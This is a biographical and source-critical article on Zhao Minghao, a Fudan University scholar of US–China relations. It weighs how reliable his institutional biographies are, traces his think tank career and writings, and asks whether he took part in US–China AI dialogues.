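# The career of Zhao Minghao, Chinese scholar of US–China relations

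## Who Zhao Minghao is and where he studied

Zhao Minghao (赵明昊) is a Chinese scholar who specialises in US–China relations. He is a professor at Fudan University's Institute of International Studies in Shanghai and deputy director of Fudan's Center for American Studies. He still held both posts on 2 December 2026, according to the note at the end of his column for the Chinese news site The Paper, *地缘技术｜打造科技-产业外交新模式* (澎湃新闻, 2026). Until 2019 he worked in Beijing at the China Center for Contemporary World Studies, the think tank of the Communist Party's International Department, which handles relations with foreign political parties.

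Readers outside China mostly encounter Zhao Minghao's name in commentary on US–China relations. China-US Focus' *Zhao Minghao* collects his English-language column, and Fan Chen's *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (2026), written for the South China Morning Post, reports on a paper about scientific ties that Zhao wrote with a graduate student. He also writes about competition in artificial intelligence, a subject of talks between the two governments since May 2024. At a presidential meeting in Washington in September 2026, the two sides agreed to hold the next AI dialogue that November and to open a channel for communication about AI incidents, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) from the state broadcaster's 央视新闻.

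### How China organises foreign-policy research

The Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body, sets the strategic direction of Chinese foreign policy. The Central Foreign Affairs Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, coordinates input from the foreign ministry, the military and the State Council (the cabinet). In *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?*, the Hamburg researcher Sabine Mokry (2025) describes think tanks and universities as an outer ring around this core. She counts 25 think tanks that focus on international affairs. Some belong to the party, the army or the central government, and others to local authorities or universities.

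How freely a researcher can work depends a good deal on who owns the institute. *Whispering advice, roaring praises* (2024), a report from the Berlin-based China institute MERICS, sorts Chinese think tanks by ownership. "Official" think tanks are units inside party or government bodies. Party secretaries run them, and they have the most direct effect on policy and work under the tightest control. The China Center for Contemporary World Studies fits this description because it is the in-house unit of a party department.

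MERICS calls university centres such as Fudan's "semi-official". They have more say over their own research but answer to a parent institution. At Renmin University in Beijing, for instance, the party committee can veto the activities of the Chongyang Institute for Financial Studies and start disciplinary measures, although MERICS thinks the committee probably interferes little with daily management or the choice of topics.

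The remaining institutes, called "civil" or non-governmental, register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs and mostly raise their own money. Since 2017 each has also needed a sponsor, either a government unit or the Federation of Social Science, to review its staffing, seminars and foreign exchanges. An institute that loses its sponsor can lose its registration.

"Non-governmental" therefore means less in China than it would in Europe or the United States. *Think Tanks in China's Foreign Policymaking* (Wu, 2025), a brief for the East Asian Institute in Singapore, describes many such bodies as "white gloves" of the party-state, meaning that they look private or academic while the party stays in command of diplomacy. Wu says they have "guided autonomy", which lets them supply background on a foreign country and propose specific measures but gives them little political independence beyond that.

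Wu and Mokry emphasize different factors in explaining whether policymakers act on expert advice. Wu observes that closer affiliation with the party-state often makes an institute more prominent in policymaking. Mokry agrees that proximity helps but adds that it also matters how strongly the leadership signals that it wants expert input. Her evidence is a set of cases in which ideas moved from expert writing into official rhetoric. Analysts at institutes in Shanghai and Guangdong, fairly far from the central government, shaped Beijing's language on reforming global economic governance because the party had been asking think tanks for more input since 2015. University scholars found it harder to influence official rhetoric after 2016, when the party tightened political control over campuses, though a few with good connections still did. Tracing ideas this way has a weakness, since an official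 and a professor may both have taken a phrase from a document that neither cites. Still, Mokry's account explains more than a simple ranking of institutes by closeness to power.

Zhao left a party think tank for a university in 2019, when, according to Mokry, the leadership was building up think tanks and showing less interest in university scholars. But Mokry judges a scholar's closeness to the state by earlier service in state bodies, state research grants and contact with officials, as well as by current employer. Zhao's years in a party department and his grants from the National Social Science Fund would count towards closeness by those criteria, so working at Fudan does not by itself make him an outsider.

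Much of the advice is in internal reports (*neibu*) that the public never sees. *China's Foreign Policy Research Institutes*, an article on the think tanks' influence over decisions, describes these reports as their chief product. The reports have different classifications, which limit who may read them, and researchers later turn some of them into journal articles. Published articles can also be recirculated internally. In 2016 Zhao published an article on how to publicise the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and trade links abroad. According to his publication list at Fudan, the internal bulletin of *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, recirculated it.

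Peking University's page *ZHAO Minghao* says that central leaders "approved" his policy reports many times. "Approved" may well be a translation of *pishi* (批示), a comment that a leader writes on a report. If so, leaders commented on his reports but may not have adopted his recommendations, because a *pishi* can ask for more work, give guidance or record a decision. Institutes compete for these comments, but outsiders cannot see them, as MERICS points out, so claims about them are very hard to check.

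Foreign scholars and former officials usually meet people like Zhao in unofficial dialogues. These are called "track two" when only scholars and retired officials attend, and "track 1.5" when serving officials join them. Fudan University's *Prof. Zhao Minghao Visits the U.S. for Academic Exchange* (2025) describes a nine-day trip in May 2025. Zhao took part in two dialogues organised by the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, one on US–China relations and one that also included Japan and South Korea. He talked to Susan Shirk and Susan Thornton, both former State Department officials, among others. MERICS values such contacts because they keep a conversation going when governments are at odds, but it warns that Chinese participants have to keep their outward message in line with official talking points. Zhao's remarks at such meetings are therefore better evidence of what Beijing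 is content for foreigners to hear than of his private opinions.

### How far to trust the biographies

Most public information about Zhao's life comes from institutions that employ or host him. The longest account is Fudan University's *ZHAO Minghao*. Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies has its own, also titled *ZHAO Minghao*. Tsinghua University in Beijing has several, because its Center for International Security and Strategy and that centre's China Forum list him separately.

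The three universities' pages largely reprint one text, so their agreement adds almost nothing to what any one of them shows. The sentence about Zhao's move to Fudan in 2019 is almost identical on all three sites. The Fudan page, the Peking University page and two of the Tsinghua pages also get the same name wrong, crediting a joint project with the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, to the "China Institute *for* International Studies" instead of the "China Institute *of* International Studies". Separate writers working from separate records would be unlikely to make the same mistake. Zhao or his office probably supplied the text, as academics commonly do, and each host then trimmed or updated it. The details may still all be correct, and Fudan presumably looked at his credentials when it hired him.

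The Fudan page is dated 15 October 2014, but its current text must be later, because it describes Zhao's arrival in 2019 and lists articles up to 2022, under a banner naming the institute a research partner of the foreign ministry for 2025–2027. The date presumably belongs to an earlier version. The publication list is itself out of date. It stops in 2022, although the Center for American Studies lists a later article, Zhao (2026), *Geopolitical Rivalry, Technological Competition, and the Renewal of U.S. Military-Industrial Complex*, in that year's first issue of the Chinese journal *Foreign Affairs Review*.

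Tsinghua University's *Zhao Minghao* (2023), dated 13 February, is the only Tsinghua biography with a usable date. It stays close to the Fudan wording and lists "Asia-Pacific security" as one of his fields. Tsinghua University's undated *ZHAO Minghao* and the current Peking University text list "technology-security nexus" instead, so they are probably later.

The latest versions of Zhao's pages at Peking University and Tsinghua University differ on a point relevant to AI diplomacy. In nearly identical paragraphs, both list events he attended with delegations from the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs and other bodies, but Peking University has "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" where Tsinghua has "China-U.S. Strategic Dialogue". These may be two meetings or two names for one. The Peking University page looks newer because it adds the Abu Dhabi Strategic Debate to his list of conferences,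 and his December 2026 column mentions a recent trip to what seems to be the same forum. He could have attended in an earlier year, so this ordering is a guess. Neither page dates the dialogue or places him in the AI talks between the two governments, which began in Geneva in May 2024.

The English page of an institute at Peking University wrongly lists Zhao, who works in Shanghai, under "Resident Fellows". The title page of his 2021 paper for the institute, *中美关系进入战略相持期*, lists him as a 特约研究员, or invited research fellow.

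Records from the time are more useful where they exist. *Minghao Zhao*, a 2013 profile from the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, already lists him at the International Department's think tank. He may have written that profile too, but he would have done so while he held the job, six years before his move to Fudan gave anyone a reason to summarise his Beijing career.

Zhao shares his name, written with the same three characters, with a computer scientist at East China Normal University, also in Shanghai. The university's page *赵明昊* describes a lecturer who finished a doctorate at Tsinghua's School of Software in June 2022 and joined the university that September. He works on computer systems and big data, and his papers cover cloud storage, cryptocurrency mining and, in 2023, a neural network for the travelling salesman problem. Someone searching a database could easily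 confuse the two, since the Fudan professor now writes about AI and has a fellowship at Tsinghua. A technical paper by "Minghao Zhao" is very unlikely to be the Fudan professor's.

### Degrees

Zhao studied at Peking University, where he took a BA in art studies, an MA in diplomatic history and a PhD in international relations. The Fudan page, the current biography at Peking University's strategy institute and all the Tsinghua versions list these three degrees. For the reasons above, they amount to roughly one source, although Peking University is at least describing its own graduate. *Minghao Zhao*, the Institute for 21st Century Questions' author page, gives his affiliation as the Charhar Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in Beijing. Its Chinese text lists him as a graduate of Peking University's School of International Studies but doesn't specify a degree.

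None of the biographies explains how he moved from art studies to diplomatic history. His historical training seems to show in one early article on the Fudan list, a 2011 piece in the Chinese journal *American Studies* (美国研究) about the Taiwanese dissident Peng Ming-min and the thaw between Washington and Beijing. Most of his other publications from around that time dealt with current American policy.

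Fudan University's biography of Zhao lists a fourth degree, a master of laws (LL.M.) in international human rights law from a joint programme of Peking University and Lund University in Sweden. It does not specify which of the two universities awarded the degree. The Tsinghua biographies and the current Peking University biography omit it. The Tsinghua entries are brief and may have left it out to save space, but that explanation is less likely for the Peking University biography, which includes his lectures at Lenovo and Tencent. The omissions are not evidence that he did not earn the degree, but only the Fudan biography lists it, and that text probably came from Zhao himself.

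The biographies do not give the years of these degrees, and they name neither his doctoral thesis nor his supervisor. The earliest articles on the Fudan list date from 2010, but they do not establish when he finished his doctorate, since he could have published them as a doctoral student or while working at a think tank and studying part-time. Fudan also mentions visiting scholarships in the United States, Italy, Japan and Taiwan, but gives no host institutions or dates.

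## Think tank work in Beijing before 2019

### The International Department's think tank

Before he moved to Fudan, Zhao worked at the China Center for Contemporary World Studies, which dates from 2010, according to Torino World Affairs Institute's *China Center for Contemporary World Studies (CCCWS)*. Its researchers study international affairs, other countries' political systems, China's strategy towards the world and models of development. The centre serves the Communist Party's International Department. The party set up the department in 1951, and it now has relations with more than 600 parties and political organisations in over 160 countries and regions, according to Lingua Sinica's *International Department of the Central Committee of the CCP*.

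The centre's work includes talks with foreigners. In spring 2015 it held a third round of track 1.5 dialogues with the Turin institute, on what to expect once China's leaders gave up their traditionally low-profile foreign policy. The Italian summary, Torino World Affairs Institute's *The Context and Premises of China's 'New Silk Road'*, doesn't mention Zhao, but such meetings seem to have been part of his job. Peking University's biography describes his work in the International Department as research on international issues and "communication of think tanks", which probably means exchanges with other institutes. The centre still holds such exchanges. Zhao Jianwei (2026) reported in *A Delegation from the China Center for Contemporary World Studies* that its director general, Wang Liyong, took a delegation to Peking University's strategy institute in May 2026.

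Zhao Minghao's biographies do not give the year he joined the centre. It opened in 2010, and he was a research fellow there by the time of the Policy Center for the New South's 2013 profile. He may have worked elsewhere in the International Department first, since Peking University describes his time in the department as long. An article he published in December 2010 on American strategy in Asia is consistent with an early start. It appeared in *Contemporary World*, which Lingua Sinica's *Contemporary World Magazine* identifies as a magazine from the International Department's publishing house, though contributors do not have to work for the department.

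By the time he left in 2019, he was a senior fellow and "deputy director for strategic studies". The biographies do not give the date of his promotion. The English title could mean that he was a deputy head of the whole centre, responsible for strategic studies, or the deputy head of a strategic studies section, a more junior post.

According to Fudan University and an older, undated Tsinghua University biography, he also won the International Department's Prize for Excellence in Policy Research. Neither source gives the year or names the winning work. The prize came from his own employer, so it is evidence that his superiors thought well of him. Outsiders can learn little from it about the quality of the research, which may have been internal.

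### The Charhar Institute

By 2014 Zhao was appearing abroad as a research fellow at the Charhar Institute in Beijing. His contributor page at the University of Southern California's Center on Public Diplomacy, *Zhao Minghao*, which has a single post from July 2014, gives this title. The author's note on a paper he wrote in October 2015 for Italy's Institute of International Affairs adds two roles: adjunct fellow at Renmin University's Chongyang Institute and member of the Chinese committee of the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific, a network for unofficial dialogue. Neither source mentions the party think tank. An undated author page in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star, *Minghao Zhao*, lists the same three affiliations in the same words.

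Han Fangming, a member of China's national political advisory body, founded the Charhar Institute in 2009 as a non-governmental think tank. It specialises in public diplomacy, meaning a country's efforts to win over foreign publics as well as foreign governments.

Zhao probably had a side affiliation with Charhar that he used with foreign audiences, rather than leaving the party centre to work there and later returning. *Zhao Minghao*, an undated speaker biography from the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, has nearly the same text as the 2013 Moroccan profile, including the mention of his column for a news site called the BRICS Post. The main difference is that its opening sentence names Charhar instead of the China Center. A change of jobs would also explain that edit, so the similarity alone does not settle the question. But the current Peking University and Tsinghua biographies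 mention his lectures at companies and not Charhar, and Fudan's long account also omits it. Those omissions would be odd if he had worked there full-time. However, no dated source places him at both institutes at once.

If that is right, European readers of his 2015 paper could not tell from the author's note that he worked for a department of the Communist Party. This looks like a small case of the "white gloves" that Wu describes, but a more ordinary explanation is that researchers with several fellowships pick the one that suits the occasion. Zhao had thought about how Chinese institutes present themselves abroad, and in 2013 he published an article on think tanks' communication with foreign audiences in *对外传播*, a Chinese journal on that subject.

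### Editing, fellowships and the Atlantic Council project

The 2013 profile also lists Zhao as executive editor of *China International Strategy Review*, a journal published by Peking University's strategy institute. The journal's call for papers (2018) invites broad essays on grand strategy and close studies of particular problems, from both Chinese and foreign scholars. The editors say they aim to support China's decisions on foreign strategy and guide the public towards a "rational" understanding of national security. In 2018 they were still moving towards double-blind review, in which author and reviewer do not know each other's names, so an executive editor in 2013 probably had considerable say over what the journal published. Zhao's biographies don't record when he gave up the post. Yu Tiejun held it by March 2026, with Wang Jisi as chief editor, according to *China International Strategy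 Review 召开2026年下半年选题会* (Cui, 2026).

Wang, a senior Peking University scholar of the United States, seems to have influenced Zhao's writing. In October 2012 Wang argued in the newspaper *Global Times* that China should "march westwards", towards Central Asia and beyond, to rebalance its strategy. Zhao used the phrase in the title of a 2015 article for the American journal *Mediterranean Quarterly*. Zhao and Wang also wrote an overview with the scholar Yuan Peng for the Chinese half of a report by Chinese and American think tanks.

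Zhao was an adjunct fellow at Peking University's Center for International and Strategic Studies, the forerunner of the university's present strategy institute. He also sat on the scientific committee of the Italian organisation Osservatorio Asia. The biographies list this membership but do not describe his work on the committee.

Zhao took part in a project that, according to Fudan, was called *Global Trends and China-US Relations* and was sponsored by the Atlantic Council and the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank. The Institute for 21st Century Questions lists him in a joint working group of the same name. His Asan biography links him to a joint working group that produced the report *China-US Cooperation: Key to the Global Future*. These are almost certainly the same group, which would make him a member of the team behind the published report.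 There is no record of which parts he drafted, if any.

Fudan's list of Zhao's visiting scholarships covers four places but gives no hosts or years. The Chinese text at the Institute for 21st Century Questions doesn't give them either. It says he went to three of the four places, the United States, Japan and Italy, "to study or lecture" (访学或讲学), so some of the visits may have been short. The text still lists him at Charhar, which suggests that he made those three trips before he joined Fudan. He had Italian publishers and a grant from Japan's Sumitomo Foundation, but neither shows that he held a scholarship in that country.

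### Strategic restraint

The idea of restraint, which runs through Zhao's early work, came from a debate in the United States. After the invasion of Iraq, scholars there disagreed about grand strategy, the overall match between a country's aims and its means. Some called for restraint, meaning fewer wars and fewer military commitments abroad. Zhao wrote about this debate twice in 2012. *Contemporary World* published his article on the Iraq war and American strategic thinking in its first issue that year. "Towards 'strategic restraint'?", published in the Chinese journal *国际政治研究*, covered the debate from the attacks of September 2001 onwards.

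In 2013 a Shanghai publisher brought out Zhao's Chinese translation of *Liberal Leviathan* by John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton. Ikenberry argues that other states accepted American power after 1945 because the United States built an international order that tied it to rules and institutions in which they had a voice. A strong country can accept such limits on how it uses its power and still be very active abroad. Zhao also wrote about the book for the journal *American Studies*, under the title "Power and rules are not enemies".

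Zhao had by then applied both kinds of restraint to China. His column for the *New York Times* appeared on 12 July 2012, and the Philippine Star reprinted it three days later. Zhao (2012), in *The predicaments of Chinese power*, set out five difficulties that came with China's rise:

- China had trouble judging its own strength. It was the world's biggest trader, yet it ranked around 120th in income per person, and 150 million of its people lived below the poverty line.
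- Population, output and military spending had not yet given it matching influence, least of all through the appeal of its political values.
- Power increasingly belonged to countries at the centre of networks, and China was new to that game.
- A stronger Chinese military would alarm other countries, which might then form coalitions against it.
- Powerful states are tempted to squander their power, so China needed "strategic restraint" in the years ahead.

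He argued for restraint because of China's territorial disputes with neighbours, rising nationalism, and the growing number of voices in Chinese foreign policy. He thought China would defeat itself if it treated any one country as the overarching threat and competed for first place, and that it would do better to create favourable surroundings. He also wanted China to embed itself further in the "open and rule-based world order", to which he saw no alternative, a passage close to Ikenberry's arguments.

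The column is blunt for an author who, according to a 2013 profile, worked in a party department. Zhao wrote that China should curb its "imperialistic impulses", a phrase Chinese officials do not normally use about their own country. Much of the rest fits the official line of the time. He assumed that the Chinese sincerely believed in their own peaceful intentions, and he asked foreigners not to exaggerate the danger. He also based his case for restraint on China's self-interest, since overreaching would hurt a country that was still poor per head and frightened its neighbours. A reader in Beijing could accept that argument without agreeing with any American complaint.

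That year he also wrote an article for party readers on how Western thinkers were reassessing the troubles of capitalism. It appeared in *红旗文稿*, a magazine from the publishers of the party journal *Qiushi*, and *Qiushi* itself printed an extract. According to Fudan's list, a research institute under the party's Organization Department, which manages appointments, then circulated the article in its reference materials.

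*Strategic Restraint: Is New-type Sino-US Relationship Possible* followed in 2016, from the People's Publishing House in Beijing. The subtitle refers to Xi Jinping's formula of a "new type of great power relations", on which Zhao had written a book chapter in 2014. His biographies give only the book's title, and Fudan's publication list records reprints of his articles in other journals but no reviews of the book. The title suggests that he saw restraint as a condition for the new relationship. He had earlier studied restraint as an American question and then recommended it to China, so he may well have called for it from both countries, but that is a guess based on the title and his earlier writing.

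### Afghanistan and the Silk Road

From 2014, Zhao wrote more about how China should use its power. That November, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, published his paper "Afghanistan and China-US Relations" in a collection on strategic cooperation between the two countries.

Zhao set out his view of Afghanistan more clearly the following year in the Italian working paper, *China's New Silk Road Initiative* (Zhao, 2015). He expected a turbulent period in Afghanistan, largely because American and NATO troops were leaving, and warned that failure there would hurt China and the whole region. He favored an economic remedy. China had promised 327 million dollars in aid by 2017 and training for 3,000 Afghan professionals, and he thought the Belt and Road could use Afghanistan as a hub between Central, South and West Asia. President Ashraf Ghani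 was proposing a trade route to Europe through Central Asia and Turkey. The plan needed a stable government in Kabul, but Ghani's government fell to the Taliban in August 2021.

In the paper, Zhao explains the Belt and Road to Europeans while the European Union was drafting a new global strategy. He gives four motives for the initiative. China's economic growth had slowed to 7 percent, and the country had too much factory capacity and a growing need for imported energy. The government wanted its poorer western provinces to catch up with the coast. Trade among developing countries had risen from 8 percent of world trade in 1990 to 24 percent in 2011, and China hoped to act as a bridge between them and the rich world. Beijing also believed that economic cooperation would reduce the instability and extremism that threatened its investments across Eurasia.

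Zhao cites his earlier column, *The predicaments of Chinese power*, in a footnote to his claim that the Belt and Road could turn China's economic resources into "real influence". The initiative is thus his answer to the second of the five difficulties. He gives the fifth much less attention. He admits that large neighbours distrust China's intentions and that China lacks the knowledge and capacity to deal with governments and other groups in Central Asia, South Asia and the Middle East. But these are obstacles to carrying out a bold plan, whereas in 2012 he had worried that China might want too much.

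Zhao reports European concerns fairly. Brussels suspected China of dividing EU members through its separate forum with Central and Eastern European countries, and feared that opaque financing would put European companies at a disadvantage. His replies are weaker. He points to a possible joint investment fund, Chinese promises to buy European equipment, and an agreement with France on projects in other countries. Any of these might benefit European companies without revealing the terms of Chinese loans to them. On Russia, writing the year after it annexed Crimea, he stays close to Beijing's position, blaming American pressure for pushing China and Russia together and advising the EU against isolating Moscow.

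Zhao called the Belt and Road an "initiative", but he departed from the official vocabulary by also calling it a "strategic necessity" and discussing it as part of China's grand strategy. Around the same time, Ding Xiaowen, a Chinese assistant minister, was insisting that it was not a strategy, and the Turin institute noticed that researchers from the China Center called it only an "initiative". Zhao's description is probably more useful to a European planner.

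Zhao also wrote about the rivalry with Washington alongside his other work. In February 2014, in his second piece for the website China-US Focus, he read the first talks of a US–Japanese working group on cyber defence as a sign that the alliance was deepening, according to the site's *Commentaries by Zhao Minghao*. By 2016 he was writing about American efforts to counterbalance China in the South China Sea. At the end of 2017 he combined his two subjects in an article on how the Belt and Road would shape "competition and cooperation" (竞合) between China and the United States. It appeared in the social science journal of Fudan University, which hired him two years later.

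## Fudan University and advisory work since 2019

### The Center for American Studies

In 2019 Zhao joined Fudan University's American centre, which opened in 1985 under Xie Xide, a president of Fudan. The university describes it as the first research body on the United States at any Chinese university. In November 2000 Fudan grouped the centre with its Japanese, Korean and Latin American research units to form the Institute of International Studies. By December 2025 the institute had 14 centres and 33 full-time academics, according to the university's overview. The American centre has ten professors and four associate professors, about two-fifths of the institute's academics if both counts are current.

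The centre regularly advises the government. The education ministry named it a key research institute in December 2000, and the foreign ministry has treated the wider institute as a policy research partner since 2013. The centre's academics work on national policy projects, attend the foreign ministry's expert meetings, and join study trips abroad that government departments organise. In 2015 the centre set up a joint research body with Peking University, the army's Academy of Military Sciences and three other partners to study the "new model" of relations between China and the United States. Zhao used the same phrase in the subtitle of his book a year later.

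The centre's regular support comes from the education ministry and the university, but it has also received money from a US Agency for International Development programme through a foundation in Washington.

Wu Xinbo has directed the centre since March 2013. He is also dean of the institute and edits the centre's journal, *Fudan American Review*. In *Golden Memories of China–U.S. Exchanges*, an essay for the centre's fortieth anniversary, he recalls meetings with Bill Clinton, Joe Biden and Barack Obama. Yuxuan Jia reports in *Wu Xinbo on Trumps's China visit* that Wu was one of two Chinese scholars at the state banquet for Donald Trump in Beijing on 14 May 2026. He sat between a White House aide and a Fox News anchor, and later told a Beijing news outlet that they were surprised to find a professor there.

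Wu Xinbo has that access, not his deputy. Zhao is not among the institute's four leaders, who are Wu as dean, a party secretary and two vice deans.

### His post and his affiliations

Zhao's biographies give 2019 as the year he joined Fudan, but none gives the date he became deputy director. He had the title by May 2025, when Fudan used it in a news item about his trip to the United States. He may have become deputy director some years earlier, because the title also appears in his Fudan biography, whose publication list stops in 2022. This is weak evidence, since the title could have been updated without the list. An undated Peking University page lists him as a research fellow of the centre and doesn't mention the deputy directorship, so he may have worked at the centre for some time before his promotion.

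Zhao is employed by Fudan, and his other roles are affiliations, some of which date from his years in Beijing. He has been affiliated with Peking University's foreign strategy institute, which publishes the journal he used to edit, since at least 2013, when the Policy Center for the New South listed the connection in its profile of him. Fudan now gives his title at the institute as "non-resident senior fellow", while Peking University gives it as "senior research fellow".

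Zhao belongs to Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which holds regular dialogues with American think tanks. *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* lists Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, as the center's founding chair. One Tsinghua page lists Zhao as a non-resident senior fellow of the center. Tsinghua's China Forum lists him as its own non-resident fellow, which China-US Focus shortens to "China Forum Expert". These could be two appointments or one.

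By 2015 Zhao had joined the Chinese national committee of the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific, a network for unofficial dialogue. Fudan's biography and the undated Peking University page list this role, but the current Peking University and China Forum biographies do not, so he may have stepped down. It is one of his few affiliations with a visible output. The council's *Regional Security Outlook 2022*, published in December 2021, included his article on how the US–China rivalry affected security in the region.

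Those two current biographies also list him as a council member of three national scholarly associations, which Fudan's does not mention. The associations cover American studies, political science and international economic relations. A seat is a sign of standing in the field, but such councils tend to be large, so it probably takes up little of his time.

The biographies also list him as a supervisor of the China-United States Exchange Foundation, but do not give a starting date or describe his duties. "Supervisor" is probably a translation of 监事, the person who checks the board's conduct and accounts in a Chinese organisation. Tung Chee-hwa, Hong Kong's former chief executive, started the foundation in 2008. It pays for exchanges between the two countries and publishes China-US Focus, so Zhao has an oversight role at the organisation that publishes his English-language column.

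### Who pays for his research

Fudan has the longest list of funders. It includes the National Social Science Fund, China's main state fund for social science research; the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body; the ministries of foreign affairs and of science and technology; the Academy of Military Sciences; and the China Development Research Foundation. The Sumitomo Foundation is the only foreign funder listed.

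Fudan describes all of this as grants. Peking University and Tsinghua say that the Social Science Fund paid for "major research projects" that Zhao led, while the planning commission, the foreign ministry and the Academy commissioned research from him. Their description is more informative because a scholar usually proposes his own project when applying for a grant, whereas an agency that commissions a study sets the question and may not publish the findings.

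None of the biographies gives a project title, a sum of money or a year. A reasonable guess is that the planning commission wanted work on the Belt and Road, which it helped to run. Zhao wrote about the initiative steadily from 2015 to 2018, including a 2016 article on how to protect its projects. The military connection is harder to trace. The Academy was Fudan's partner in the 2015 joint research body, but Zhao was still in Beijing then and could have met its researchers without Fudan's help. Chinese journal articles normally acknowledge their grants in a footnote, so a reader could match at least the Social Science Fund money to particular articles, but commissioned work may have left no public trace.

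Fudan says he has also briefed the planning commission and the foreign ministry in person. The other two universities list lectures at the National Defense University, at the central government's liaison office in Macao, and at the China Pudong Executive Leadership Academy in Shanghai, which trains party and government officials. This is ordinary work for an expert, and it is easier to believe than the claims about the top leadership.

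### Reports to the leadership

Fudan makes the boldest of those claims, that Zhao's policy reports "have informed" high-ranking leaders, including members of the seven-person Politburo Standing Committee. Peking University and Tsinghua refer more vaguely to "top leadership". The three universities largely share one text, so these are two wordings of the same claim. Neither version gives a year, a subject or a leader's name.

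The claim is still believable, because Zhao spent years in a party department that writes for the leadership and now works at an institute with a formal role in advising the foreign ministry. But the dates are missing. If leaders saw his reports before 2019, the reports would have reached them through the International Department's own channels, as a colleague's might have. In that case the claim would have little bearing on his reach as a Fudan professor.

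A copy of a report with a leader's written comment on it would settle the matter, as would a notice from the office that received the report and passed it on. Chinese universities often count such notices towards promotion, and Fudan may well have one on file, but the reports themselves are normally confidential. The closest thing to public evidence is the 2016 article on publicising the Belt and Road that *Qiushi*'s internal bulletin recirculated. Fudan gives the issue number as 68, so someone with access to the bulletin could check, but that would confirm only that the article went to the bulletin's readers, not that it reached the Standing Committee.

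If the claim is entirely true, Zhao's reports got past the offices that decide what leaders see, and someone in those offices thought them useful. But they may not have changed any decisions. A leader might read several papers on the same American election and take most notice of the one that supports what he already meant to do. Even a report he agreed with could have come after the decision. Mokry's approach, which compares expert writing with later official language, could be tried on Zhao's published articles, but not on reports that no outsider has read.

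### The American trip of May 2025

Zhao's unofficial diplomacy is easier to follow, at least as to whom he meets. Fudan University recorded his stops and meetings on a trip from 4 to 12 May 2025, which was mainly for the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's two dialogues.

Participants included scholars from Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment, the Stimson Center, the Asia Society, Yale and Princeton. The Japanese institutions included the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, and the Korean ones included the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses. The Russian Academy of Sciences was also represented, though Fudan doesn't explain why. Some participants had close ties to government despite the "unofficial" label. The Congressional Research Service works for the US Congress, and the Korea National Diplomatic Academy belongs to South Korea's foreign ministry, so what was said could reach serving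 officials fairly quickly.

In New York Zhao also visited the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and talked to its vice president, Jan Carol Berris. On 8 May he was at Yale, where he met historians, area specialists and scholars from the law school's Paul Tsai China Center. He then went to the University of California, San Diego, for a symposium on climate and US–China relations. While there he also answered audience questions at a forum, the only part of the trip that Fudan describes as open to the public.

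Besides Susan Shirk and Susan Thornton, Zhao met other former officials. Fudan names Jeffrey Shafer, once an under secretary at the US Treasury; Josh Cartin, who had worked at the National Security Council; Lee Sang-hyun, who used to run policy planning at South Korea's foreign ministry; and Roberto Zapata, who had been Mexico's ambassador to the World Trade Organization. Former officials like these know how their governments reach decisions and can discuss policy without committing anyone to it, and some may return to office.

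Fudan's account includes no quotations from Zhao and no results. This is normal, since organisers of closed meetings commonly forbid participants to attribute remarks, but it leaves no way to judge whether he persuaded anyone or mostly repeated Beijing's position. He may have written up the conversations for Chinese officials, though Fudan doesn't mention a report.

In November 2025, Zhao went to Da Nang for an annual conference on the South China Sea, with more than 50 speakers from over 30 countries, according to Fudan University's *Prof. Zhao Minghao Visits Vietnam for Academic Exchange* (2025). The Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam hosted the conference, and Vietnam has its own claims against China in those waters.

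### The "China-U.S. AI Dialogue"

Peking University's biography of Zhao lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" where Tsinghua's lists a "Strategic Dialogue". A hurried reader of the Peking University version could conclude that he has negotiated with the American government about AI.

Serving officials conduct the governments' own talks. At the first round, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the two sides exchanged views on risks and global governance, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Yang Tao of the Chinese foreign ministry co-chaired it with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. In September 2026 the two sides held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue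 on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Another was due in Shenzhen, on "superintelligence", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). No source places Zhao in any of these rounds, though his *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition* (2026) favours gradual talks between the two countries.

Both biographies list the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), which organises unofficial diplomacy, among the bodies that assembled the delegations. This is a better lead, because CPIFA runs a series called the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue. The second meeting took place by video on 7 August 2024, according to CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024). The third, also by video, was on 28 February 2025 and dealt with current risks in AI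 governance. CPIFA's president, Wang Chao, chaired the Chinese side both times. Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and the former treasury secretary Larry Summers chaired the American side.

CPIFA's *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) names seven other Chinese participants, including the former ambassador Cui Tiankai, the Tsinghua governance scholar Xue Lan and a senior vice president of Baidu. Zhao is not listed, but he could still have taken part, because CPIFA presents the names as examples, and for the August meeting it names only Wang and Cui.

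This series is probably the one listed in the Peking University biography, since the organiser and most of the name match. The words "track two" are missing, but that is a small objection. The biography next lists a "China-Canada Track 1.5 Forum", whereas CPIFA's *The Eighth Meeting of China-Canada Track Two Dialogue Held in Montreal* (2024) uses "track two" for CPIFA's own Canadian series. Either the biography uses these labels loosely or Zhao attended a different Canadian forum.

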